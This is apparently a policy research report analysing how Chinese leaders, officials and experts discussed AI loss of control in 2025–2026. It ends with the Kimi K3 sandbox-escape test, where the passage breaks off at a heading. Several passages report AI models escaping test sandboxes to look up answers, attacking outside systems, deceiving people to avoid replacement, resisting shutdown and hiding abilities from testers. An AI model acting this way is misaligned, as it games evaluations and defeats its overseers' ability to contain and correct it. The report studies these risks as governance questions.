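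Weng uses Chernobyl to make a general point about modern technology undermining the progress it brings. He doesn't use it to argue that runaway technology threatens the country that builds it, though it would illustrate that well because the Soviet reactor did its worst damage inside the Soviet Union. In his review of earlier research on technology out of control, the only work he connects to national security is about foreign systems such as ChatGPT, which might spread ideology and infringe China's digital sovereignty. His article also carries little authority because he is a doctoral student, even though he is affiliated with the party's own school and the article had funding from a national research fund.

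Zhou Hui, a much more senior figure, is deputy director of an office for internet and information law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and led one of the two groups that have drafted model AI laws. In an essay that Concordia AI reported on in late 2025, he proposes a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. The government would presumably have other ways to stop a company in an ordinary case, but with a written power, officials would know in advance who could act and when.

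The self-threat argument supports the same restraint, though Zhou's reasoning is different. He cites scientists who warn that superintelligent systems with the wrong goals could threaten humanity's survival. He also acknowledges that China's legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law, which leaves no law that could include his safety valve.

Zeng Yi, one of the scientists behind the red lines, answered the objection about timing in *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a newspaper dialogue looking back on 2025. He called failed alignment and loss of control the core risks of superintelligence. He said that today's models already deceive people to avoid being replaced, which makes systems that surpass humans in every respect even more worrying.

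### What official and corporate documents discuss

Expert essays may misrepresent how much attention governments and companies give a subject. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including regulations, standards, draft laws, company white papers and reports that accompany new models. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and tagged 430 passages by risk or policy. They then judged whether Chinese and American views on each subject overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly.

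They found moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, with both sides worried about chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. They found only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human control, and called these "undeniably a much more widely discussed issue in the U.S."

The comparison has some weaknesses. The three American company documents came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which regularly discuss such dangers, while the 13 Chinese ones came from a wider range of firms. The American government passages came largely from President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how consistently they had tagged the texts. They also excluded think-tank reports and international declarations, where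 Chinese writers have discussed loss of control.

Their finding is still good evidence about the spring of 2024, before the Third Plenum decision and TC260's first framework. Part of the difference remained in November 2025, when CAICT observed in a report that foreign safety tests emphasize the most advanced risks and models' malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether models obey domestic laws, policies and values.

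Siddiqui and colleagues noticed that Chinese testers fit new dangers into old categories. CAICT, for example, placed hazardous chemicals under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. But an AI that evades human control has no obvious place in a list of forbidden content, so someone has to persuade the bureaucracy to create a category for it.

### How far the experts go

None of these experts makes the full self-threat argument, because none claims that the government of the country that builds a runaway AI would lose power before its rivals. Lu and Li Yan make part of the argument. They accept that advanced AI could escape control and treat this as a matter for security policy, but they describe a danger that all countries share. Zhou and Weng go further towards restraining developers, but to protect humanity or social order. CAICT accepts the danger but leaves it for later.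 The 2024 CICIR essay and Lan and Kang's article make a different part of the argument. They address the state's interest in its own safety, but not AI escaping control.

CAICT and Weng disagree mainly about how likely loss of control is and when it could happen. Events could narrow that disagreement, because the danger becomes harder to call immature the more often models resist shutdown or break out of tests. TC260's list of incidents in September 2026 suggests that regulators were already adjusting.

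The fear of falling behind is harder to counter with that kind of evidence. Overcoming it would require showing either that a runaway system would hurt its builder more than anyone else, or that the Americans would slow down too. No one cited here has tried to prove the first, and Li's account of American strategy gives Chinese readers little reason to expect the second.

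## Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech of July 2026

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said in Shanghai that AI was advancing so fast that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, believes this was his first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. She was one of five specialists who discussed the speech in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

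Officials all over China copy Xi's wording, so his mention of loss of control matters more than recommendations to the leadership from scholars such as Lu Chuanying and Li Yan. But he used the term only once, near the end of a speech mainly about growth, openness and help for poorer countries.

### The occasion

Xi gave the speech to open the World AI Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai has hosted since 2018. He had never attended before, but he sent a letter to the first conference calling AI a development opportunity that raised new issues in law, security, employment and ethics (Thome, 2026, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*).

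The day before the speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan among the reported members, but no major Western democracy.

Relations with Washington were tense when Xi spoke. *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era* (Ma, 2026) reported that President Trump had just accused China, in a prime-time broadcast, of the "largest compromise of election data in history". The two governments were also preparing for talks on AI. Xi therefore had diplomatic reasons to sound responsible, whatever he thought about the risk of losing control over AI.

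### The safety passages

*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), the official bilingual text of the speech, is about 1,350 words long in English. About a seventh of it, roughly 185 words, concerns safety. Those words are in the second of Xi's four main points, a short paragraph on China's record, and one sentence of the conclusion. The other three main points are about openness and economic growth, cultural diversity, and global governance.

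Xi devoted more words, about 270, to WAICO and China's other contributions abroad. He promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with six international groupings, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

In his second point, Xi asked governments to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). *Neisheng* (内生) means "arising from within", so an inherent risk comes from the technology itself and a secondary one follows from it. Arcesati thinks the distinction may be a sign that Xi worries about safety flaws in the design of models. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who contributed to Graylin and Triolo's collection, thinks the distinction overlaps with Western concerns about control and misuse.

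The phrase is weak evidence on its own, because a model's tendency to make things up is also an inherent flaw. The version of TC260's framework then in use classed escape from human control as an indirect effect of AI, not a technical defect. If Xi's drafters had that classification in mind, they counted loss of control among the secondary risks.

Xi then called for laws and for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". He had asked the Politburo for much the same things in April 2025. In Shanghai he said in the same sentence that these measures should prevent abuse and malicious use and "ensure that AI is always under human control". The demand for human control was not new, but linking it to the emergency systems made it harder to argue that officials wanted those systems only to deal with misuse by people.

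Xi ended the point by opposing "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which was probably a complaint about American export controls. This was the only time he explicitly mentioned national security in the speech.

The paragraph on China's record sounds more cautious in English than in Chinese. In the official translation, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", while in the original it gives development and *anquan* equal weight (发展和安全并重). Xi added that AI should be like a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily.

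Three years earlier, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, had used the image of a horse to make a darker point. He told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, quotes the remark. Foreign audiences had therefore heard a Chinese official warn about losing control of AI well before Xi used the term.

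In the official English version, preventing loss of control is one of several tasks in the conclusion. The Chinese version ties this task to the pace of the technology with a "the more..., the more..." construction, so the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against *shikong*. Xi did not conclude that anyone should slow AI down, and he did not define *shikong*. AI is the subject of the sentence, so he evidently meant AI getting out of control in some sense, but the text is no more specific.

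### What Xi told the Politburo in January

Xi had already used *shikong* at a closed Politburo study session on 30 January 2026. The session was about "future industries", including quantum technology, biomanufacturing, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and robots. In the full text of his remarks, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Planning Ahead for and Developing Future Industries"), Xi told officials to prepare for "new types of risk" such as technology getting out of control (技术失控), ethical failures and data abuse. The same sentence contains the formula about monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

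The January warning about technologies going out of control covered everything on the agenda, including biomanufacturing and AI. In July Xi applied the term to AI specifically.

The January warning about technology getting out of control became public only around the end of May, when the party's leading theory journal, *Qiushi*, printed the speech. The official summary released the day after the speech, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), mentioned only a need to "guard against related risks".

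The summary of the April 2025 session on AI does not mention loss of control either, which seemed to suggest that the subject was not on Xi's mind. The January case weakens that argument because it shows that a summary can leave out this kind of remark. But editors may have added the phrase before publication, since *Qiushi* prints prepared texts, not recordings.

Yu Xiaohui of CAICT gave the January lecture. Two months earlier, the institute had given loss of control a medium-to-low priority. Yu's topic was much broader than AI, so the session is poor evidence that he had changed the institute's view or persuaded Xi of anything.

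On 8 July, nine days before the Shanghai speech, Xi addressed about 4,300 scientists and officials in Beijing. The last of his six points was science ethics and safety, according to the text in Hubei Daily (2026). He said the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly evident, and asked for better early warning and emergency response. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

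Xi did not use *shikong* in that speech, although he was speaking to scientists, a natural audience for the term. His use of it in the January text, when he was speaking only to the party's leaders, suggests that he does not reserve it for foreigners.

### A wider meaning of human control

Arcesati also pointed, without giving a title, to an essay that *Qiushi* published the day before the Shanghai speech. The description fits *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans"; Wen Ping, 2026), which went online on 15 July. Wen Ping is a pen name used for commentaries, so the essay probably reflects an editorial line more than one person's opinion.

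Wen worries that people will stop using their own judgement and submit to algorithms. In the essay's most serious scenario, AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities, and ordinary people, unable to understand or question how it works, become "data nodes" instead of the masters of technology. Wen blames Western thinking that values efficiency above all, and responds with Marx's view that machines extend human powers and Confucius's teaching that a gentleman is not a mere utensil.

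In this scenario, people who depend on an algorithm could lose the habit of deciding for themselves even if it works exactly as its designers intended. This is close to the slow, "passive" loss of control that Bengio and colleagues set aside. Wen proposes ethics reviews, legal duties for companies, and lessons to help the public understand AI, which suit this slower danger. Wen does not use the word *shikong* or mention deception, self-copying or resistance to shutdown in the essay.

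Arcesati infers that, if the essay is taken at face value, the party may be moving towards a broad idea of human control that includes people's judgement and power. Under that idea, a government could satisfy Xi's phrase "always under human control" by keeping a person in charge of important decisions, without asking whether that person could stop a capable system that resisted. But the essay quotes Xi's 8 July speech and was published before his Shanghai speech, so it cannot be an official explanation of what he meant in Shanghai.

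### Competing readings

Arcesati calls the explicit reference to loss of control new and interesting, but finds no clear sign that China's leaders share foreign AI safety researchers' worry about alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers intend. Arcesati's reading, which stays closest to the text, is that Xi's words could indicate a stronger worry about systems that behave unpredictably, a broader and more ordinary concern.

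Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" in the speech. She notes that leaders used to mention safety in passing or at the end of their remarks, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place. She attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models. In her view, officials could treat dangers from the most advanced AI as distant while Chinese models lagged behind American ones, but those dangers are more immediate for China now that its models are approaching the frontier.

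Her explanation is plausible and fits the timing, since the Chinese company Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3 model just before the conference. But she says countries must also engage with shared concerns to be credible as global leaders, and she leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. Better models could have made Xi more worried, more ambitious, or both.

Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium China, expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter official limits on what Chinese companies may release. She notes that Xi repeated his support for open source, which gives China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. Stricter limits are hard to reconcile with that support, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

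Others read the speech mainly as a bid for leadership. Thome describes how WAIC grew from a showcase for domestic policy into a platform for China's global ambitions, and treats WAICO as the main result of the 2026 meeting. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) likewise reported a challenge to American dominance through open models, and did not mention loss of control. On this view, Xi included the safety passage to persuade other governments to trust him with the rules.

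The occasion and the share of the speech given to each topic both support the view that Xi was seeking international leadership on AI. That view explains less well why he mentioned loss of control at all. Many of the governments he was courting want training, computing power and cheap models, and he could have satisfied them with the old formula "safe, reliable and controllable". His January remarks to the Politburo are even harder to explain as an effort to impress a foreign audience.

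Paul Triolo, who attended the conference, called Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking", though another visitor came away with the opposite impression. In 2025, Triolo had thought Chinese leaders were probably falling behind the United States in their idea of an existential threat. He reports that a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me".

Alvin Wang Graylin, who like Triolo is a fellow at the Asia Society, spoke to people close to the regulators and found that they still understood safety mainly as control of information. He says that the leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance, and that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to win much support. He thinks cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI has better prospects.

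The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Triolo was describing the top leader's words and a growing community of safety researchers, while Graylin was describing the daily priorities of regulators and companies. A new phrase from Xi may take months to change those priorities, and Graylin was asking about them within days of the speech.

MIRI's memo presents the speech as one of many signs that China is willing to coordinate on AI. It quotes the lines on human control and loss of control but leaves out Xi's objection to overstretching national security, which comes directly after the first of them. The omission makes the passage look more like an offer to Washington than it was. Xi could also be willing to negotiate under any of the other readings, including the one in which he mainly wants to write the rules.

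### Evidence that would separate them

One test is whether a leadership text for Chinese officials describes AI deceiving its testers or resisting shutdown, which would resolve Arcesati's doubt about alignment. TC260 described both in September 2026, but it does not speak for Xi. If later speeches return to "safe, reliable and controllable" without *shikong* (loss of control), the Shanghai phrase will look like rhetoric for one occasion.

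Rules on companies would be better evidence. Xiaomeng Lu noted in July that China imposed only modest requirements on the general-purpose models behind chatbots and other products. If China required models to be tested for dangerous behaviour before release and could delay those that failed, that would support both her reading and Schaefer's. If it ran many training programmes abroad under WAICO but placed no new duties on developers at home, that would support the leadership reading.

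Restrictions on open models are harder to interpret. Arcesati observed that reported plans to limit foreign access to Chinese models might come from concern about alignment or from fear of leaking technology. A government that only wanted to protect secrets could let Chinese firms use a model freely, but one afraid of losing control would have to restrict it in China too, because the model could escape there as easily as anywhere else. By late October China had new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI described as "not the end of open weight". Export controls are designed to limit foreign access, so they provide little evidence about whether the government fears loss of control.

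By mid-September, other evidence of the speech's effect on policy was mixed. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions no new binding rule resulting from the speech, but it reports that Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation.

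The regulators' guidelines on AI agents listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk in May, two months before the speech, alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. The regulators told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The timing suggests that Xi's drafters took up a term that was already common among regulators, who used it for failures from which a company could recover.

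### Humanity, China and the party

In Shanghai, Xi presented loss of control as a problem for humanity. He asked how "we human beings" should get along with thinking machines, and wanted AI to remain under human control so that it could serve human wellbeing. He did not mention the Communist Party or suggest that an uncontrolled system would hurt China more than other countries. He had little reason to discuss what might weaken his own government in front of representatives from dozens of others.

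The January text is more revealing because Xi was speaking to the Politburo. He did mention the party there, calling for stronger centralized leadership by the Central Committee just before he warned about technology getting out of control. He argued that ministries might otherwise issue conflicting policies and scatter their efforts. He treated the party as the authority that would manage the risk, not as something the risk might destroy.

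Xi also told the Politburo that these risks should be managed well to create a favourable environment for innovation and industrial growth. In the version *Qiushi* published, he describes technology out of control as a threat to the orderly development of new industries and does not connect it with the survival of party rule, though he may have been franker in the meeting itself.

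## The state security minister on AI and the survival of party rule

Xi did not describe loss of control as a danger to party rule, either in Shanghai or before the Politburo. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had more reason to do so. His ministry is China's civilian intelligence service and is also responsible for political security, so its work includes considering how the party might fall. On 13 September 2026, Chen published an article in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the CAC's magazine, warning that enemies' use of AI directly threatens the country's political security. The six risks he listed do not include an AI escaping its operators.

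### Six risks and the people behind them

The title, as Caixin (2026), a Chinese news outlet, printed it, promises both a security barrier for AI and the technology's "healthy and orderly" development. Chen begins with Xi's guidance on AI, which he sets out in eight points. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, the first point is that China must treat AI as a strategic industry. The second makes innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline. Chen thus endorses rapid development before he turns to the dangers, which he gives in this order:

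1. Political security. Hostile forces and people with ulterior motives use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours and stir up antagonism.
2. Cyberattacks. Some countries and organizations can use AI to find software flaws in bulk, link them into a route of attack and carry out complex intrusions. This endangers China's critical infrastructure.
3. Theft and leaks of secrets. Foreign intelligence services collect data with AI tools, while careless Chinese users put sensitive material into foreign AI products. Chen also blames flaws in open-source agents such as the "lobster", a Chinese nickname for the agent OpenClaw.
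4. Technological monopoly. Countries that are ahead in AI use entity lists, technology controls, industry standards and closed models to hold others back, in the name of national security.
5. Strain on the governance of society. The causes here are opaque algorithms, poisoned data, misuse of personal information, automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible, and laws that lag behind the technology.
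6. Warfare. Whoever has the better algorithms will hold the initiative on the battlefield. Chen's example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, where AI helped to identify targets and support decisions.

Enemies or rivals are behind five of the six risks on Chen's list. The exception is the fifth, because an algorithm can be biased or impossible to explain without foreign involvement. The list supports the conclusion of *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, that Chen views AI's risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

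The sentence that attracted most attention abroad ends the minister's discussion of the first risk. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) gives it in English as "This poses a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security". The three adjectives closely follow the official definition of political security. In the Chinese version, the hostile forces and their accomplices pose the threat, and AI makes their work easier.

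Chen does not explain how rumours could endanger the party, but the translator, Cowhig, suggests a plausible mechanism in the introduction. An adversary could use AI to cheaply mass-produce talk that is persuasive, varied and apparently human. Censors have long dealt with copied slogans and paid commenters, but thousands of messages that all differ are harder to filter. Chen opens the same passage with figures on AI use in China, including more than 500 million users by June 2026. He may have meant that a population accustomed to AI is a larger target, but he doesn't say so.

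### Where loss of control is missing

Chen does not use the term *shikong* (loss of control) in describing any of the six risks. He comes closest to the idea when discussing cyberattacks, writing that network conflict has entered a stage of fully automatic attack and defence, with "AI against AI". He attributes this ability to countries and organizations and does not suggest that they might lose control of their tools, although an automatic attack could go further than its owner wanted.

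Chen's remark about the lobster agent concerns control more directly. He warns that outsiders could remotely use the agent's administrative permissions on a user's device. Control would then pass from the user to another person, whereas in true loss of control nobody has it. His concern about the automated decisions in the fifth risk is whom to hold responsible for them.

China Daily's account of Chen's remedies doesn't mention loss of control either. Chen restates Xi's guidance at length, so a phrase about human control would be unsurprising in that part of the article. Such a phrase would count for less than listing loss of control among the risks, since a list of dangers indicates what a ministry intends to work on.

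Chen could have drawn on Xi's line about forestalling loss of control, which a Xinhua commentary (2026) had repeated two days after the Shanghai speech, warning that runaway AI could harm human wellbeing. Business Standard notes that Chen's fourth risk echoes Xi's complaint in the same speech about stretching the concept of national security. Chen therefore seems to have had the speech in mind, but his list of risks to China includes Xi's complaint about foreign governments and omits his warning about the technology.

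The CAC, which runs the magazine, had described the dangers differently twelve days earlier. At a press conference on 1 September, Wang Lihong, a deputy director of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five AI risks, according to the state television report *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (央视新闻, 2026). The second was that leaps in models' abilities were overturning the old approach to security and that "extreme loss-of-control risk" had begun to appear. Wang cited recent incidents at several technology giants in which agents undergoing safety tests escaped their isolated test environments, evaded safety limits and attacked real systems outside them. TC260 described similar incidents in version 3.0 of its framework the day after Chen's article came out.

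The most likely explanation for the difference is a division of labour. The Ministry of State Security catches spies and watches for subversion, so its minister lists those threats and leaves engineering failures to the regulator. Political caution may also have played a part, since a minister might hesitate to write that China's own technology could bring down the party. But caution cannot explain the whole omission, because Wang had already discussed escaping models in public without mentioning the party, and Chen could have done the same.

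By mid-September, a Chinese minister had publicly warned of AI's threat to the political system and a CAC official of AI getting out of control, but neither had said that an out-of-control AI would threaten the political system.

### From the 2023 warning to the 2026 list

The ministry had been warning the public about AI for some years. On 16 November 2023 it published an article on resolving the national security challenges AI brings. Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an American law firm's summary of the article, lists data theft, cyberattacks, economic security and military security, "and other risks". The ministry already wanted a solid security barrier, built partly through better laws. Chen used the same image in his title almost three years later.

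| Danger | Ministry's post, November 2023, as summarized by Akin Gump | CAC official, 1 September 2026 | Chen, 13 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile political propaganda | Not named | Partly: harmful content is in the fourth risk, foreign values in the fifth | First |
| Cyberattacks | Second | Second | Second, with two American models named |
| Theft or leaks of data | First | Part of the third | Third |
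| Economic or technological pressure | Third | Fifth | Fourth |
| Bias and opaque or unaccountable systems | Not named | First | Fifth |
| Military use | Fourth | Not named | Sixth |
| AI acting outside human control | Not named | Second | Not named |

The most striking change is that Chen's list begins with political security, which the 2023 summary does not name. It is hard to say how much of this reflects a change of mind. The summary's "other risks" could have included propaganda, and political security comes first in Chinese doctrine, so a minister writing a full list would tend to start with it. Data theft fell from first place to third, though Chen still gave it a full paragraph. All the dangers named in 2023 still appeared in 2026.

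The change in the passage on cyberattacks is easier to interpret because Chen names particular products. The ministry's list of dangers grew longer and more specific between the two dates, but it still did not include loss of control, even though the CAC official used the term that same month.

### What American models changed

Chen presents two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a sign that network conflict has entered a new stage. He argues that AI makes it faster to find software flaws, write malicious programs and use them as weapons, so many more groups can carry out attacks that once took skilled people and a lot of money. Wang said defenders' traditional approach of patching known holes and applying fixed rules breaks down when a model can find new holes faster than people can close them.

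Both of Chen's examples are American, which made it easy for him to treat advances in AI as additions to a rival's arsenal. He does not discuss what a similarly capable Chinese model might do.

A few Californian programmers reported that AI had helped them write a "worm" for the Chinese app WeChat. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one victim to the next. The worm could easily have compromised millions of accounts if released, according to *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News. Chen does not mention the case in his list, but it illustrates how his first two risks could combine. An attacker who controlled millions of real accounts could use them to spread political rumours that readers would believe came from friends.

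AFP's reporters interpret Chen's warning as a sign that hacking by AI has changed how Beijing sees the technology's dangers. Until then, they write, Chinese policymakers had concentrated on immediate problems such as deepfakes and child safety. Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, told them AI risk had become a higher priority because of recent jumps in ability, prominent incidents that served as "warning shots", and the worrying pace at which AI development was being automated. Only the first of these reasons is clearly reflected in Chen's six risks. The other two have more to do with developers losing control of their systems, and they appear in the regulator's texts.

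Tse also said that Beijing sees AI as like electricity or the car, very useful and ultimately manageable through regulation. Chen's article fits that description. Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology hedge fund, told AFP that the cybersecurity effects of agents acting without human oversight would rank very high among the government's concerns. Wang's remarks support this better than Chen's article, which mentions agents only as a way for secrets to leak.

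### Two ways for AI to threaten the regime

Chen warns that enemies will use AI against the party. Foreign headlines made this sound like the self-threat argument, that an AI will escape the party's control along with everyone else's. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that AI's risks included "threatening the security of the country's political regime", and Business Standard ran a headline about AI threatening political stability. Both are fair summaries, but they fit either argument.

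Much of Chen's list depends on China having enemies. Without them, nobody would be flooding its networks with hostile propaganda, but an AI system that resisted shutdown would be just as dangerous.

The two meanings also lead to different policies. A government that fears enemies armed with AI has reasons to build faster. It needs its own AI to detect fake accounts, find flaws in its software before attackers do, and match foreign armies, and its own chips so that a rival cannot cut off the supply. If a government instead fears that AI will escape human control, it has a reason to hold back its most capable systems until somebody can show that they will stay under control, and it worries about domestic systems as much as foreign ones.

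Most of Chen's remedies, as China Daily reports them, follow from the first fear. He recommends more research into the foundations of AI, including chips and software, and opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers". He also asks for closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor risks and give early warning, and faster work on laws covering AI research, development, use and oversight. The reviews and laws could slow some projects, but Chen does not propose that China build less capable AI or delay it. According to Business Standard, he did not mention American AI companies' calls that same weekend to slow down.

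Three days after Chen's article, the journalist Li Zhengwei (2026) stated the policy conclusion more openly in the party newspaper *Guangming Daily*. Li argued that China must quickly build intelligent, active defences and fight "AI with AI" because attackers now use AI.

Li's commentary also mixes the two fears. Li warns that if someone maliciously exploits an agent with wide permissions, it may break into systems and serve attackers as a "springboard" or a "Trojan horse", and calls this an "extreme loss-of-control risk". Two weeks earlier, Wang had used the same images for agents that attackers take over, but reserved "extreme loss of control" for a separate entry about models that break out of tests. Li instead applies the term to hostile use. A reader who searched Chinese newspapers for *shikong* would count the article as evidence of concern about runaway AI, although every danger in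 that passage starts with a criminal or a spy.

### Whether the two fears lead to the same place

The distinction between hostile use of AI and loss of control over it may seem to matter little in practice, because a state that fears hostile AI must also secure its own systems. An enemy can corrupt the data that a Chinese model learns from or take over an agent on a Chinese official's computer, and Chen warns about both poisoned data and remotely operated agents. The usual defences work in either case. Narrow permissions limit the damage from an agent whether a spy has hijacked it or it has gone out of control by itself, and a monitoring platform can detect strange behaviour before anyone knows who, if anyone, ordered it.

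Some events would also belong to both categories. A worm like the one built for WeChat has a human author, but once it starts spreading it needs no further orders, and its author may have no way to stop it.

Wang's list suggests an even closer connection, because Wang put models' growing skill at finding flaws and their escapes from test environments under one heading. The grouping makes sense, since a model that can break into other people's systems is better equipped to escape its own. An official who began with Chen's worry about Mythos could come to fear escape by asking what such a model might do to the people running it.

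So the objection holds for how China operates the AI it already has, but it is much weaker on what China should build and how soon. Inspectors who worry about enemies look for foreign components, leaked data and signs of tampering. A Chinese model that hid its abilities from its testers could pass that inspection because no foreigner had touched it. Replacing foreign AI with Chinese AI, the obvious remedy, shuts out foreign spies but does not reduce the risk that a system escapes human control. It could increase that risk if ministries and power companies give a trusted domestic system wider permissions than they would give an American one.

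Automatic defence creates a similar problem. If attacks arrive faster than people can react, defenders will want agents that can act throughout a network without waiting for approval. Out of fear of their enemies, they would be giving those agents the access that a runaway system needs.

An intelligence service may also misread the evidence. Investigators who find an intruder in a sensitive network will naturally suspect a foreign government, and they will usually be right. But if the intruder were a Chinese AI agent acting outside its instructions, that suspicion would slow them down, and they might blame the United States for an accident that began in China. Chen's six risks would help them little, because none of them involves a Chinese model attacking a system without being told to.

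## Kimi K3 and the conduct of Chinese developers

On 7 August 2026, five weeks before Chen's article appeared, the American cybersecurity research firm Frontier Security disclosed that Kimi K3, a Chinese model made by Moonshot, had got out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. The firm had given K3 a series of hacking problems, and the model found a way onto the internet and looked up the answers. Chen's list leaves out this kind of failure.

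Frontier Security ran the test on its own, and the British AI Security Institute took no part, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026). The sandbox software comes from the institute, which offers it free to testers worldwide. News coverage nonetheless often tied the episode to the British government, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times (2026) described the sandbox as the institute's.

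Frontier Security and the institute disagree about what went wrong. Yaron Singer, the firm's chief executive, accepts that the sandbox had a gap, but says K3 chose to use it and lacks the guardrails of other advanced models. The institute blames the way the firm set up the software, but the firm says it kept the default settings.

Both may be partly right, since a gap in the sandbox explains how K3 could leave but not why it did. Singer's comparison with other models is harder to accept. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also left their test environments in the preceding weeks, but they then broke into other organizations' systems, which K3 did not try to do. Matt Fredrikson, head of the AI security company Gray Swan, found the result unsurprising, because a model with a goal and no clear limits may find its own way to the answer.

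Nothing suggests that the testers had trouble stopping K3, so its escape was not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. It would rank near the bottom of the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. But some of the American incidents involved models that their makers had not yet released, whereas Moonshot had published K3's weights (its trained parameters) on 27 July. Anyone could have downloaded a copy in the eleven days before Frontier Security disclosed the escape.

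### A quiet reception in China

Moonshot declined to comment, according to the Chinese financial newspaper 每日经济新闻 (*Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？*, 2026). Chinese officials do not appear to have responded publicly to the test.

Chinese officials had been quick to defend K3 in July. When the White House's science and technology director accused Moonshot of secretly copying Anthropic's technology to build the model, the foreign ministry's spokesman answered the next day. He objected to turning trade and technology into political issues, according to Phoenix TV's *美方指控中国人工智能企业抄袭，外交部回应* (2026). Officials would be expected to answer a White House accusation but not a start-up's test result, so their silence in August is only weak evidence of indifference.

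Regulators did discuss escaped models a few weeks later. The incidents that Wang Lihong of the CAC described on 1 September ended in attacks on real systems, which fits the American cases but not K3. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework also mentions models that escaped test environments and connected to outside networks. K3 could be one of them, but TC260 did not name the models.

The Chinese press covered the story openly, and some of the coverage was cheerful. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026), published by the technology outlet QbitAI, calls K3 a star pupil that fled the sandbox just to find the answers. The headline uses *shikong* ("loss of control"), and the text says K3 lost control only a little. In ordinary Chinese journalism, then, the word can describe a model that cheats on a test.

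The financial newspaper reassured its readers in a different way, by stressing that Chinese models are much weaker at cyberattacks than American ones. It relied on UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart. 每日经济新闻 gives these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest American model |
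|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws in browser software, overall score | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| The hardest stage of that test, 41 tasks | 0 completed | 20 completed on average |
| Simulated attack on a company network, 32 steps | Reached step 17 on average | Reached step 28.5 on average |

These figures are evidence against Singer's description of K3 as "a very good hacking model", but the newspaper made them sound more reassuring than they are. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, and the assessors concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself once it had access.

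Wang Tiezhen, who used to manage relations with Asian developers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, told the newspaper that K3 had shown no aggressive behaviour. He thought the leading open models could not yet carry out a complete attack, but he wanted independent auditors to start work before models became more capable. His advice is close to CAICT's for distant risks, except that he wants outsiders to check the companies now.

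Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, was more complacent. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the dangers Americans were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged a need for balance. Frontier Security's finding weakens his premise, because K3 left its sandbox despite being behind the best American models.

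### What Moonshot changed, and why

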